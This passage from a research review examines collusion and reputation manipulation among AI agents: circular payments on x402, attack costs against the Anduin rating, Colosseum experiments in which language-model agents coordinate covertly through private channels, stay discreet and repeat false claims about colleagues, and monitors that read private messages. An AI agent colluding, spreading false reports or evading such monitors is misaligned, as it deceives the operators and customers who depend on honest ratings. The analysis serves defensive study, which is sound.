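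According to an unconfirmed figure, about 17,000 people own the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That would be an average of about 88 agents per owner. An owner can direct all its agents to praise the same service, so that service's witnesses are not a random sample of the network. They may share an owner, even though a few agents drawn at random would probably have different ones. Five colluders were enough to defeat four honest witnesses in the earlier filtering example, and an owner with 88 agents could supply far more than five. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many independent owners are behind a service's witnesses, and cannot work this out from the number of accounts or the network-wide average.

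### Payments that return to the payer

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verified payment or task. This would exclude reviewers who had never been customers. But colluders could still pay each other and return the money, much as Maze users earned points by sending each other files they already had.

Ling and colleagues show how common circular payments are. They analysed 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026:

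| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same account, or around a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another account in a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In one linked group, a funder gave 337 accounts $40 or $50 each. The accounts made 31.6 million payments to a single service, which returned 98 per cent of its receipts to the funder. Such activity is cheap because the facilitators pay the transaction fees, which came to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

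These figures show that neither the number of payments nor their total value is a reliable measure of a provider's popularity. They do not show that anyone used a false reputation to cheat a customer. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that some payments within linked groups may be a wallet company's internal bookkeeping, and Xiong and colleagues leave the question of whether manipulated ratings have caused losses to future research.

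### Following the money from the buyer

Anduin assumes that attackers can fake payments among their own accounts, and gives weight to payments that cost the attackers real money. Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments made on 16 blockchains from 23 March to 26 August 2026. The payments came from 162,882 buyers, went to 50,390 providers and were worth $6.1 million in total. The median payment was one cent.

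Anduin turns these records into a graph with buyers on one side and providers on the other. Each link represents the payments from one buyer to one provider. To rate a transcription service for the publisher's agent, Anduin looks for routes with three links:

1. The publisher has paid a scanning firm, B.
2. Another customer has also paid B.
3. That customer has paid the transcription service.

The other customer acts as a witness, but its evidence is what it bought. A service gets no rating if no such route reaches it.

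Suppose the publisher has paid B $4. One of B's other customers has paid $8 to B and $8 to the transcription service, and a second has paid $1 to each. Anduin's three ratings give different scores:

- **Maximum flow** gives 4, because the score cannot exceed what the publisher itself has paid its known providers.
- **Summation** calculates a flow through each customer separately and adds them up. The first contributes 4 and the second 1, for a total of 5.
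- **Amplified flow** multiplies the publisher's $4 by the number of customers who have paid both firms, here two, before calculating the maximum flow. This gives 8.

The two variants exist because maximum flow often gives several providers the same top score. In the tests, this happened for 78 per cent of buyers.

### What a fake payment costs

The cost of adding a false link to the graph depends on who controls each end:

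- A payment between two of the attacker's own accounts costs only the transaction fee.
- A payment to an independent provider costs its full value plus the fee.
- A payment from an honest buyer is impossible to fake, because the buyer has to sign it.

An attacker promoting a bad transcription service can create any number of fake customers and have them pay the service large sums, since the money stays within the group. But Anduin ignores these customers unless they have also paid one of the publisher's known providers, such as B, which keeps the money. The maximum-flow bound explained earlier therefore limits the bad service's score to the total the attacker pays independent providers. Ramji and colleagues prove that this limit applies to all three ratings, however many accounts the attacker creates.

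In the example, the attacker would have to pay B $4 to tie with the honest service under maximum flow, more than $5 to beat it under summation, and more than $8 under amplified flow. Amplified flow costs the attacker most here because it gives the honest service the highest score. The real cost would be lower if the attacker had a use for B's scans.

Two simpler ratings are easier to manipulate. Usage ranking counts all payments to a provider, including those from the attacker's own accounts. Collaborative filtering counts how many other customers of the known providers have also paid the candidate. It ignores the amounts, so each fake customer needs to make only two tiny payments, one to a known provider and one to the candidate.

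### Predictions and simulated attacks

Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from the 90 days of payments up to 21 June, then checked which new provider each buyer paid next. They could test only 813 of 136,646 buyers, because the others did not buy from a suitable new provider in the following 30 days. Each buyer's list contained 381 candidate providers on average. To test attacks, they added a fake provider to the data and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to rank it first on all 813 lists.

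The table gives the results with each payment weighted by its value plus an assumed transaction fee of $0.017. The first three ratings rank providers without these weights.

| Rating | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place on every list | Cost as a share of the 813 buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage ranking | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Other customers' spending at the candidate | 12.1% | $0.02 | Almost 0% |
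| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11% |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10% |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% |

When Anduin weighted payments by the logarithm of the amount paid, amplified flow's success rate rose to 23.6 per cent, meaning it ranked the buyer's next provider first for about 192 of the 813 buyers. Usage ranking did this for about 30 buyers and collaborative filtering for about 189. Anduin and collaborative filtering predict purchases almost equally well, so Anduin's advantage is its resistance to attack.

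The cost percentages are shares of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent in total. They do not measure what an attacker could earn, so they cannot show whether an attack would be profitable.

An attacker could use fake payments to reach the top ten of the usage ranking for $848. Taking first place would be much more expensive because it would require 12.8 million fake payments. Both cost estimates include transaction fees, which facilitators normally pay on x402, so an attacker would normally spend less.

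### How far the costs hold

The cost of an attack averages 20 per cent of what buyers had spent, but it varies widely between them. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291, or 2.3 per cent of that. The top 79 buyers accounted for 91 per cent of all spending, and capturing their lists would cost 15 per cent of what they had spent. Adding the other 734 buyers would cost another $2,769, or 74 per cent of their spending, so an attacker looking for profit would presumably leave them out.

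The 20 per cent cost and the 23.6 per cent prediction rate also come from different settings, and the logarithm that produced the better prediction would make attacks cheaper. Suppose the publisher has paid B $100, and an honest customer has paid $100 to B and $100 to a transcription service. If payments are weighted by value alone, the service scores 100, so an attacker has to spend more than $100 to beat it. If they are weighted by logarithm, the service scores ln(1 + 100), or about 4.6. Fifty fake customers that each pay B ten cents produce a score of 50 × ln(1.1), or about 4.8, so the attacker can beat the service for $5 plus fees.

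Including fees in the weights creates another weakness when the facilitator pays them. A thousand payments to B of a tenth of a cent each would cost the attacker $1 but add $18 to the weights, because each payment also counts as $0.017 in fees. Weighting payments by value alone would remove this weakness. With those weights, amplified flow still ranked the next provider first for 22.5 per cent of buyers, but Ramji and colleagues did not report the cost of attacks.

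The assumption that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers is a more serious limit for a defence against collusion, because it excludes the sacrificial witness. If B joins the ring, it can refund the fake customers, so their payments cost only the fees. Maximum flow still limits the bad service's score to the $4 that the publisher paid B, but under summation and amplified flow each new fake customer can raise the score without limit. Anduin's best-performing rating therefore resists one attacker with many accounts much better than it resists a ring that includes one of the buyer's known providers.

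Some of the purchases used to test Anduin may not have been genuine choices. The payments are real transactions and only the attackers were simulated, but Ramji and colleagues removed only payments that accounts made to themselves. In Ling and colleagues' data, about 81 per cent of the payments left after that step stayed within closed or linked groups. The share in Anduin's data could be quite different, because the two datasets cover different periods and blockchains. But if some of the 813 buyers were an operator's scripted accounts, a rating could predict their purchases simply because the operator's other accounts had already made the same ones.

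Even a genuine payment is poor evidence of quality. An x402 buyer pays before receiving the service, and a dissatisfied customer leaves the same record as a satisfied one. Repeat business would be more informative, but 51 per cent of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer had paid a provider, amplified flow ranked the next provider first for 25.5 per cent of buyers, its best result at this window length. They did not calculate an attack cost for this version because the attacker would have to spend time as well as money. Their tests measured whether Anduin predicted the buyer's choice and did not assess whether that choice was good.

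Anduin uses only payments, so attackers cannot directly bad-mouth a rival, but customers also cannot warn each other about a bad service. New providers have no rating until a buyer connected to the evaluator's network pays them, and new buyers receive no ratings at all.

The researchers did this work at Circle, which issues USDC and sells payment infrastructure for AI agents. The company would benefit if people trusted markets that use its token, so independent tests would be particularly useful.

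### Stakes and varied partners in AGNT2

Anduin works with existing payment records, whereas a new network could charge agents for joining or restrict how they earn a reputation. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AGNT2*, propose a blockchain network on which AI agents would hire and pay each other. It has three defences against agents that build reputations through sham jobs:

- Each agent must lock up a minimum stake, so creating twenty fake partners requires twenty stakes.
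- The reputation formula gives more weight to work with many different partners, so repeated jobs within a small group soon add little.
- The network looks for unusual patterns of dealing and freezes the reputations of suspicious agents until someone has reviewed them.

Ruan and Zhang built and measured some parts of AGNT2, including its payment contracts, but they have not tested its defences against collusion, which they support only by argument. They have not set the size of the stake or the weight given to varied partners, and they describe the protection as a deterrent rather than a guarantee.

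The stake would probably deter a single attacker with many accounts more than a ring of established firms. If the minimum were 10 credits, an attacker would have to tie up 200 credits to create twenty fake partners, though it would lose only the use of the money if it later recovered the stakes. Five real firms that had already put up their stakes could start praising each other without staking more. Their honest customers would also give them the varied partners that the formula rewards.

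In ordinary markets, a few partners usually account for most of an agent's dealings, so AGNT2 would flag an agent for review if it divided its dealings too evenly. But Ruan and Zhang's own description of the attack assumes that colluders can schedule sham jobs to resemble normal traffic. Honest agents may also deviate from the expected pattern. For example, four small publishers that hired each other equally often could have their reputations frozen while they waited for a review.

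## Experiments on collusion and reputation among AI agents

People decide to collude through fake reviewers and circular payments, and their software carries out the plan. Agents built on language models could also start colluding on their own, because they can discuss a plan in ordinary language. Some researchers have tested whether they do, and others have built reputation systems for such agents and simulated attacks on those systems.

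### Do AI agents collude without instructions?

*Colosseum* tests for task collusion, so its agents do not rate each other. They work as a team in one of three simulated settings. In a hospital, departments schedule patients while a "provisioner" moves supplies between them. In a software company, engineers choose which jobs to take. In the third setting, assistants arrange meetings for their users. The agents discuss their plans for several rounds, then each one acts.

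To create a possible coalition, the researchers picked two agents at random and gave them a private channel. In the "unprompted" condition, these two had the same instructions as the rest of the team, and nothing suggested that they should use the channel against the others. In the "prompted" condition, the researchers told them to maximise their joint reward. A control group had only the public channel.

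The researchers measured actions and messages separately. An agent's regret is the extra credit it could have earned by acting differently while everyone else acted the same. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If two engineers with a private channel each have a regret of 1, and the other four each have a regret of 3, the advantage is 2. Another language model reads the agents' messages and scores the conversation for collusion from 0 to 5.

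The researchers ran this test on nineteen models:

| Change from the control group | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

*Colosseum* concludes from the unprompted results that most models have a propensity to collude. But the count of eleven includes any increase, however small. If the private channel made no difference and each model was equally likely to move up or down, eleven or more would move up about a third of the time, and fifteen or more about 1 per cent of the time. In the paper's own statistical test, the average advantage without prompting rose by 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero.

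The change in the agents' messages was more reliable but small. The average collusion score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. On one of the judging model's three scales, a score of 1 means "very weak hints" and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one unprompted message, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague would. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra communication channel.

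One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show an effect on actions. The researchers repeated its test with 50 random set-ups instead of ten, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They call this result exploratory because they chose the model for its high score in the first round. Larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones.

### When talk does not become action

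Agents that planned to collude often failed to do it, which *Colosseum* calls "collusion on paper". In one test, two colluding agents running the model Kimi K2 gained little even when they could choose their jobs before anyone else, and they did not take better jobs that were available. Across the nineteen models, those whose messages looked more collusive did not gain a larger advantage. An operator that monitored only messages would therefore suspect different agents from one that monitored only results.

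The harm a coalition did also depended on what its members controlled. In the hospital, coalitions that included the provisioner achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of departments. When told to be discreet, such a coalition usually gained an advantage while the hospital's overall results stayed close to normal. An agent that rated its colleagues by those results would have had no reason to complain, so a reputation model would have had no complaints to use as evidence of collusion.

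The risk also exists outside tests designed to study collusion. *Colosseum* warns that agents may use message boards to pursue an aim other than their assigned one, and refers to an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents in the experiment acted only once after their discussion, so the measured rates are a poor guide to what agents will do over longer tasks.

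### Repeating a false claim

In the experiment closest to rating collusion, which used the meeting setting, several agents repeated the same false claim about a colleague, for example that it was away all week. In most of the communication networks tested, the other agents' belief in the claim typically rose roughly linearly with the number of agents repeating it. This resembles bad-mouthing, and the agents responded much as a plain average would, giving a claim more weight when more agents made it.

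One of the two defences that worked in *Colosseum*'s tests was to give every agent an unalterable record of the colleague's real availability. The number of agents that accepted the false claim fell from 8 out of 40 to none. The liars sent about as many messages as before, so the record caused the drop. This defence needs a record that can settle the claim, as a calendar does for availability, and no such record exists for whether a transcription service did good work.

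The other defence was a monitor that read the private channel and posted any coordination it found on the public board. Across 40 paired runs with prompted colluders, it reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. But the researchers told the monitor to flag any private agreement about who would take which job, whether or not it affected others. Two engineers who agreed not to duplicate work would have counted as colluders. The researchers did not report how often the monitor flagged harmless agreements. In an open market, the operator may not be able to read the agents' private messages.

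### Agents that judge each other's answers

Reputation can also determine how much an agent's judgement counts. *FORTYTWO* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of independently run computers, called nodes, that use different language models to answer the same question. Each node also judges pairs of other nodes' answers, choosing the better one and writing a short explanation. Assigning the pairs pseudo-randomly makes it harder for colluders to arrange to judge only each other.

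The network combines these choices with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed to rank competitors from the results of individual matches. In its basic form, the model gives every answer a quality score π and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j at

π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The scores are fitted to match the judges' choices as closely as possible. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this method chose the right answer 85.9 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 per cent for a simple majority vote among the same models. Comparing answers can therefore work better than counting how many nodes gave each one, but the experiment did not test whether the network resists colluders.

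Each node's influence depends on its reputation R, which changes after every round:

new R = α × old R + (1 − α) × accuracy

where α sets how much the node's past counts. A colluding pair shows how slowly this can work. In the following example, the numbers are invented. Eight honest judges compare a colluding node's answer with a better one, and two of them prefer the colluder's. With equal weights, the colluder's answer has a fitted probability of 2/8, or 0.25. If an accomplice also votes for it, the probability rises to 3/9, or 0.33.

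In this example, every judge starts with a reputation of 0.8, and α is 0.9. The accomplice votes honestly about other nodes but always supports its partner, and its overall accuracy is 0.5. Its reputation falls to 0.77 after one round and 0.60 after ten. Over those ten rounds, the probability for its partner's answer falls only from 0.33 to 0.31. The accomplice loses influence over every answer it judges, although it lies about only one node.

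A more precise rule would reduce the weight of two nodes' votes for each other according to how much more often they support each other than other judges support them. Here the other judges prefer the colluder's answer 25 per cent of the time, and the accomplice prefers it every time. If the network multiplied the accomplice's vote by the ratio, 0.25, the probability would fall to 2.25/8.25, or 0.27. That is close to the honest result, and the accomplice's other votes would keep their full weight. Three colluders could weaken this rule by supporting each other in a circle, as they could with the methods that detect mutual praise.

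Larger groups of colluders can exploit the reputation formula. Larin and colleagues reward nodes partly for agreeing with the consensus, and if three of five nodes collude, they can decide what the consensus is. Suppose all five start with a reputation of 0.6, α is again 0.9, the colluders always agree with the result and the honest nodes agree half the time. If accuracy were measured only by agreement with the consensus, the colluders' share of the total weight would grow from 60 to 71 per cent in ten rounds.

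The network reduces this risk by testing nodes on calibration questions before they can judge. The tests take computing power, so running many fake nodes requires a lot of it. They do less to stop a ring of capable nodes, which can answer the questions correctly and then lie about each other's work. Larin and colleagues found that accuracy fell by only 0.12 per cent when questions contained distracting or hostile text, compared with 6.20 per cent for a single model. That test measured resistance to misleading questions rather than to collusion among judges.

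### A clique of agents that hire each other

A market could instead rank agents by how often others hire them and how well they do the work. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, designed a ranking called AgentRank-UC that uses both. Each customer regularly reports how many jobs it gave each provider, how many succeeded, and their quality, speed, cost and risk. The algorithm calculates a usage score x and a competence score y for every agent, both by a method similar to PageRank. An agent's final rank is proportional to

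x^p × y^(1 − p)

where p sets the balance between the two. An agent needs a reasonable score on both to rank highly.

They tested the ranking against a clique of five to ten mediocre agents that mostly hired each other. The clique's members succeeded about half the time, compared with about 80 per cent for strong agents, and were slightly slower and riskier than average. The table shows the results for three types of task after 36 rounds:

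| Ranking method | Clique's share of all rank | Average competence of the top ten other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Usage and competence combined | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Competence only | 0.08 to 0.09 | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Observed success rate | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.87 to 0.88 |

Compared with ranking by usage alone, ranking by competence alone reduced the clique's share by nearly half and the combined method reduced it by about a quarter, so adding usage made the ranking easier for the clique to exploit. The clique's overall gain is hard to tell because its size varied. If the market had 100 agents, as in the other experiments, an equal share would have been 0.05 for a clique of five and 0.10 for a clique of ten.

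The test was also easier than a real attack would be, because the clique never lied about how jobs turned out. The simulation used the provider's true ability to decide whether each job succeeded, then passed that result to the ranking. The clique faked its popularity but did not commit ballot stuffing, the attack competence scores are most vulnerable to.

Even without lying, a clique can raise its competence score if its members hire each other more often. The algorithm multiplies a customer's assessment of each provider by the number of jobs, then converts the results into shares. If a clique member gives 90 jobs to accomplices and 10 to good outsiders, and rates the accomplices' work at 0.5 and the outsiders' at 1, the accomplices receive 45/(45 + 10), or 82 per cent, of the competence it passes on. If it lied and rated the accomplices at 1.5, they would receive 93 per cent. The lie adds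 fairly little because the number of jobs already gives the accomplices most of the competence.

This weakens the ranking's mathematical guarantee. Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove a limit on the clique's share of rank, assuming that collusion leaves the competence links unchanged, but extra jobs within the clique change those links. The limit is also loose. If ten of 100 agents collude and hold 8 per cent of the competence score, with p at 0.5, uniform starting scores and a typical PageRank setting of 0.85, the proof shows only that the clique gets less than about 88 per cent of all rank.

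The market would have other safeguards, which the simulation did not test. Providers could confirm how many jobs they had received, but an accomplice would also confirm the clique's jobs. The operator would also audit between 1 and 5 per cent of the links between customers and providers in each reporting period. A clique of five has 20 such links for each type of task, so the chance of auditing at least one is between 18 and 64 per cent. Since the clique's jobs did take place, an auditor that checked only for that would find nothing wrong.

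### When separate scores for each skill help

AgentRank-UC can rank agents separately for each type of task, and FIRE+ scores an agent's work separately from its reports. Both designs split one score into several, which leaves less evidence for each. Xia and Wang studied when splitting the score is worthwhile for agents with different skills.

A simulation with twelve agents and four skills compared three ways of scoring agents. A single score per agent is stable but misleading if agents are specialised. A separate score for each skill is fair to specialists but unreliable when it rests on only one or two jobs. The third approach also scores each skill separately, but uses some evidence from related skills. It worked best when agents differed greatly, evidence was scarce and ability in one skill was a good predictor of ability in another. With specialised agents and one job per skill, sharing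 evidence reduced the average loss of competence from 0.176 to 0.107. With plenty of evidence, it made little difference.

Xia and Wang then used published records of 14 agents attempting 168 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. Choosing the best agent for each app would have completed 91 tasks, compared with 82 for always choosing the agent with the best overall record. On a harder set of 380 tasks, choosing by app raised the average score by only 0.01, compared with 0.04 on the first set. These figures may overstate the benefit of scoring agents separately for each app, because the researchers chose the best agents and measured their success on the same records. With about 24 tasks per app, some agents probably ranked first by luck.

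The benefit therefore depends on the market, but borrowing always brings the risk that an agent uses a good record in one skill to win work in another where it is incompetent. Estimating from the data which skills were related did not stop this attack, because the attacker chose two skills that were related among honest agents.

The same risk applies to witnesses. A new witness has no record of accurate reports, so an evaluator may be tempted to judge it by the quality of its work. A sacrificial witness exploits this mistake of using evidence about one skill to judge another.

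Xia and Wang could leave out witnesses because a program checked every AppWorld task. Once an evaluator has a verified record of a job, it does not matter who passed that record on. Xia and Wang note that methods for judging other agents' reports matter again when the evidence consists of opinions that nobody can verify.

### Paying colluders to report each other

Some defences do not use ratings. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding agents that report collusion. The scheme is for systems of robots, drones and vehicles, where it can be hard to tell a deliberate deviation from a sensor error or a slipping gripper. Physical damage may happen before anyone has observed enough behaviour to be sure.

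The scheme has four main steps:

1. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins.
2. An agent that knows about collusion can report it anonymously, but has to pay another deposit to do so.
3. If the report is valid, the reporter gets its reporting deposit back and a reward, which can come from the colluders' deposits.
4. If the report is invalid, the reporter loses its reporting deposit.

The aim is to make each colluder better off reporting the others than staying loyal. A program on a blockchain holds the money and pays the rewards, so no participant can refuse to pay. This costs about $0.30.

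In a hypothetical example, three transcription services agree to quote the same high price. Each expects to gain 50 credits from the agreement and has paid a deposit of 100. If one reports the other two and receives their deposits, it earns 200 credits and gives up the 50, for a net gain of 150. Each service knows that the others have the same incentive, so the agreement is risky to join.

The ring can respond by asking each member to post collateral, which the member loses if it reports the ring. In this example, collateral above 150 credits would make loyalty the better choice again. Liu and colleagues anticipate this attack and keep reporters anonymous so that the ring cannot tell whose collateral to take. They use a ring signature, a cryptographic method that proves a message came from someone in a group without revealing who. But if only two agents knew about the agreement, the one that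 did not report it knows who did. A larger ring could avoid having to identify the reporter by agreeing that all members forfeit their collateral after any report.

False reports are equivalent to bad-mouthing. With a reward of 200 credits and a reporting deposit of 50, a false accusation is profitable on average if its chance of success exceeds 20 per cent, since 0.2 × 200 equals 0.8 × 50. A larger deposit would discourage more false reports but could also deter honest agents with good but incomplete evidence. The scheme gives insiders a reason to supply evidence of collusion, but the system manager still has to assess that evidence and decide which reports are true.

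Liu and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations and with physical robots. They report that it led members to betray colluding groups, brought performance close to the level without collusion, and did better than defences that react to bad behaviour. These results support the scheme for agents that respond to payments as its designers intend. In their analysis, Liu and colleagues assume that each agent is an independent party pursuing its own payoff, and that the manager is honest.

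Agents with a common owner would not fit that description. If one company owned all three transcription services, a reward of 200 credits would only move money from two of its accounts to a third, and the company would lose its profit from the agreement. One owner may run many agents on a network such as Moltbook, and those agents might have no reason to report each other. An agent built on a language model might also ignore the reward because it has instructions to be loyal.

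### What carries over from FIRE+

None of these experiments tests FIRE+ with agents built on language models, so the rest of this section relies on how FIRE+ operates to analyze which parts of its design would still work with such agents.

Separating trust in partners from trust in witnesses should carry over easily to AI agents, because the reasons for it do not depend on how the agents work internally. A language model that writes excellent code may give careless or dishonest reports about other agents, and an evaluator can record the two separately with little extra work. The main difficulty is that an evaluator may never hear from the same witness often enough to judge it.

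AI agents are less certain to have stable identities. FIRE+ predicts an agent's behaviour from the record under its name, but an owner can change the agent's model or instructions overnight and keep the name. An honest record would then belong to what is effectively a different agent. FIRE gives recent ratings more weight, which would help an evaluator notice the change, but only after some bad reports. Whitewashing is also easy, because an owner can copy an agent caught lying and restart it under a new name with the same instructions.

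The assumption that witnesses are independent may be the hardest to preserve. Agents that run the same model can make the same mistake without colluding. Suppose a transcription service leaves out footnotes, and one popular model tends not to notice. Four customers' agents run that model, and all four rate the service +0.6. A fifth customer's agent runs another model, notices the missing footnotes and rates the service −0.5.

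With equal weights, the average is +0.38. The four mistaken ratings are 0.22 away from it and the accurate one is 0.88 away. With a tolerance of 0.4 or 0.8, FIRE+'s rule would lower confidence in the only accurate witness. The result is the same as if four colluders had outvoted an honest customer, even though no witness lied.

The evaluator would normally correct this by hiring the service and judging the work itself. But if the evaluator also runs the popular model, it may overlook the footnotes too and rate the job +0.6. FIRE's credibility check would then give the four mistaken witnesses the highest credibility rating and the accurate one −1, because the accurate witness's report differs from the evaluator's rating by 1.1. The check assumes that the evaluator's own experience is a fair test of other agents' reports, which is false if they all miss the same errors.

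A standard statistical formula shows how little extra copies can add. If n witnesses have errors with the same correlation ρ between every pair, their average is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent witnesses. With a correlation of 0.8, five witnesses are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.25. With a correlation of 0.2, five are worth 2.8. How strongly the errors of real agents correlate would depend on their models, their instructions and the kind of work they were judging.

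Similar mistakes would also make copies of one model look like a ring when a method compares ratings to find colluders. Expelling the copies would be unjust if they had not agreed to collude, but counting them as separate witnesses would be wrong too. An evaluator could give the whole group roughly the weight of one witness without accusing any member. This discount would also limit the influence of a real ring whose members gave identical ratings.

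To apply it, the evaluator needs to know which witnesses are alike. Owners may not reveal which model they use, and the evaluator could not easily verify their claims if they did. The evaluator could instead send witnesses sample transcripts with known faults and see which witnesses miss the same faults, much as Fortytwo tests its nodes before they can judge. This could reveal shared blind spots, but colluders could assess the samples honestly and lie only in real reports.

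How much this matters depends on whether someone can check the work. If a program can verify the task, such as making a payment or passing software tests, the evaluator can use the verified results and has little need for witnesses. For a translation, a legal summary or a piece of research, the evaluator may not be able to tell good work from bad even after paying for it. It then needs witnesses most, but is also least able to check reliably whether they told the truth.
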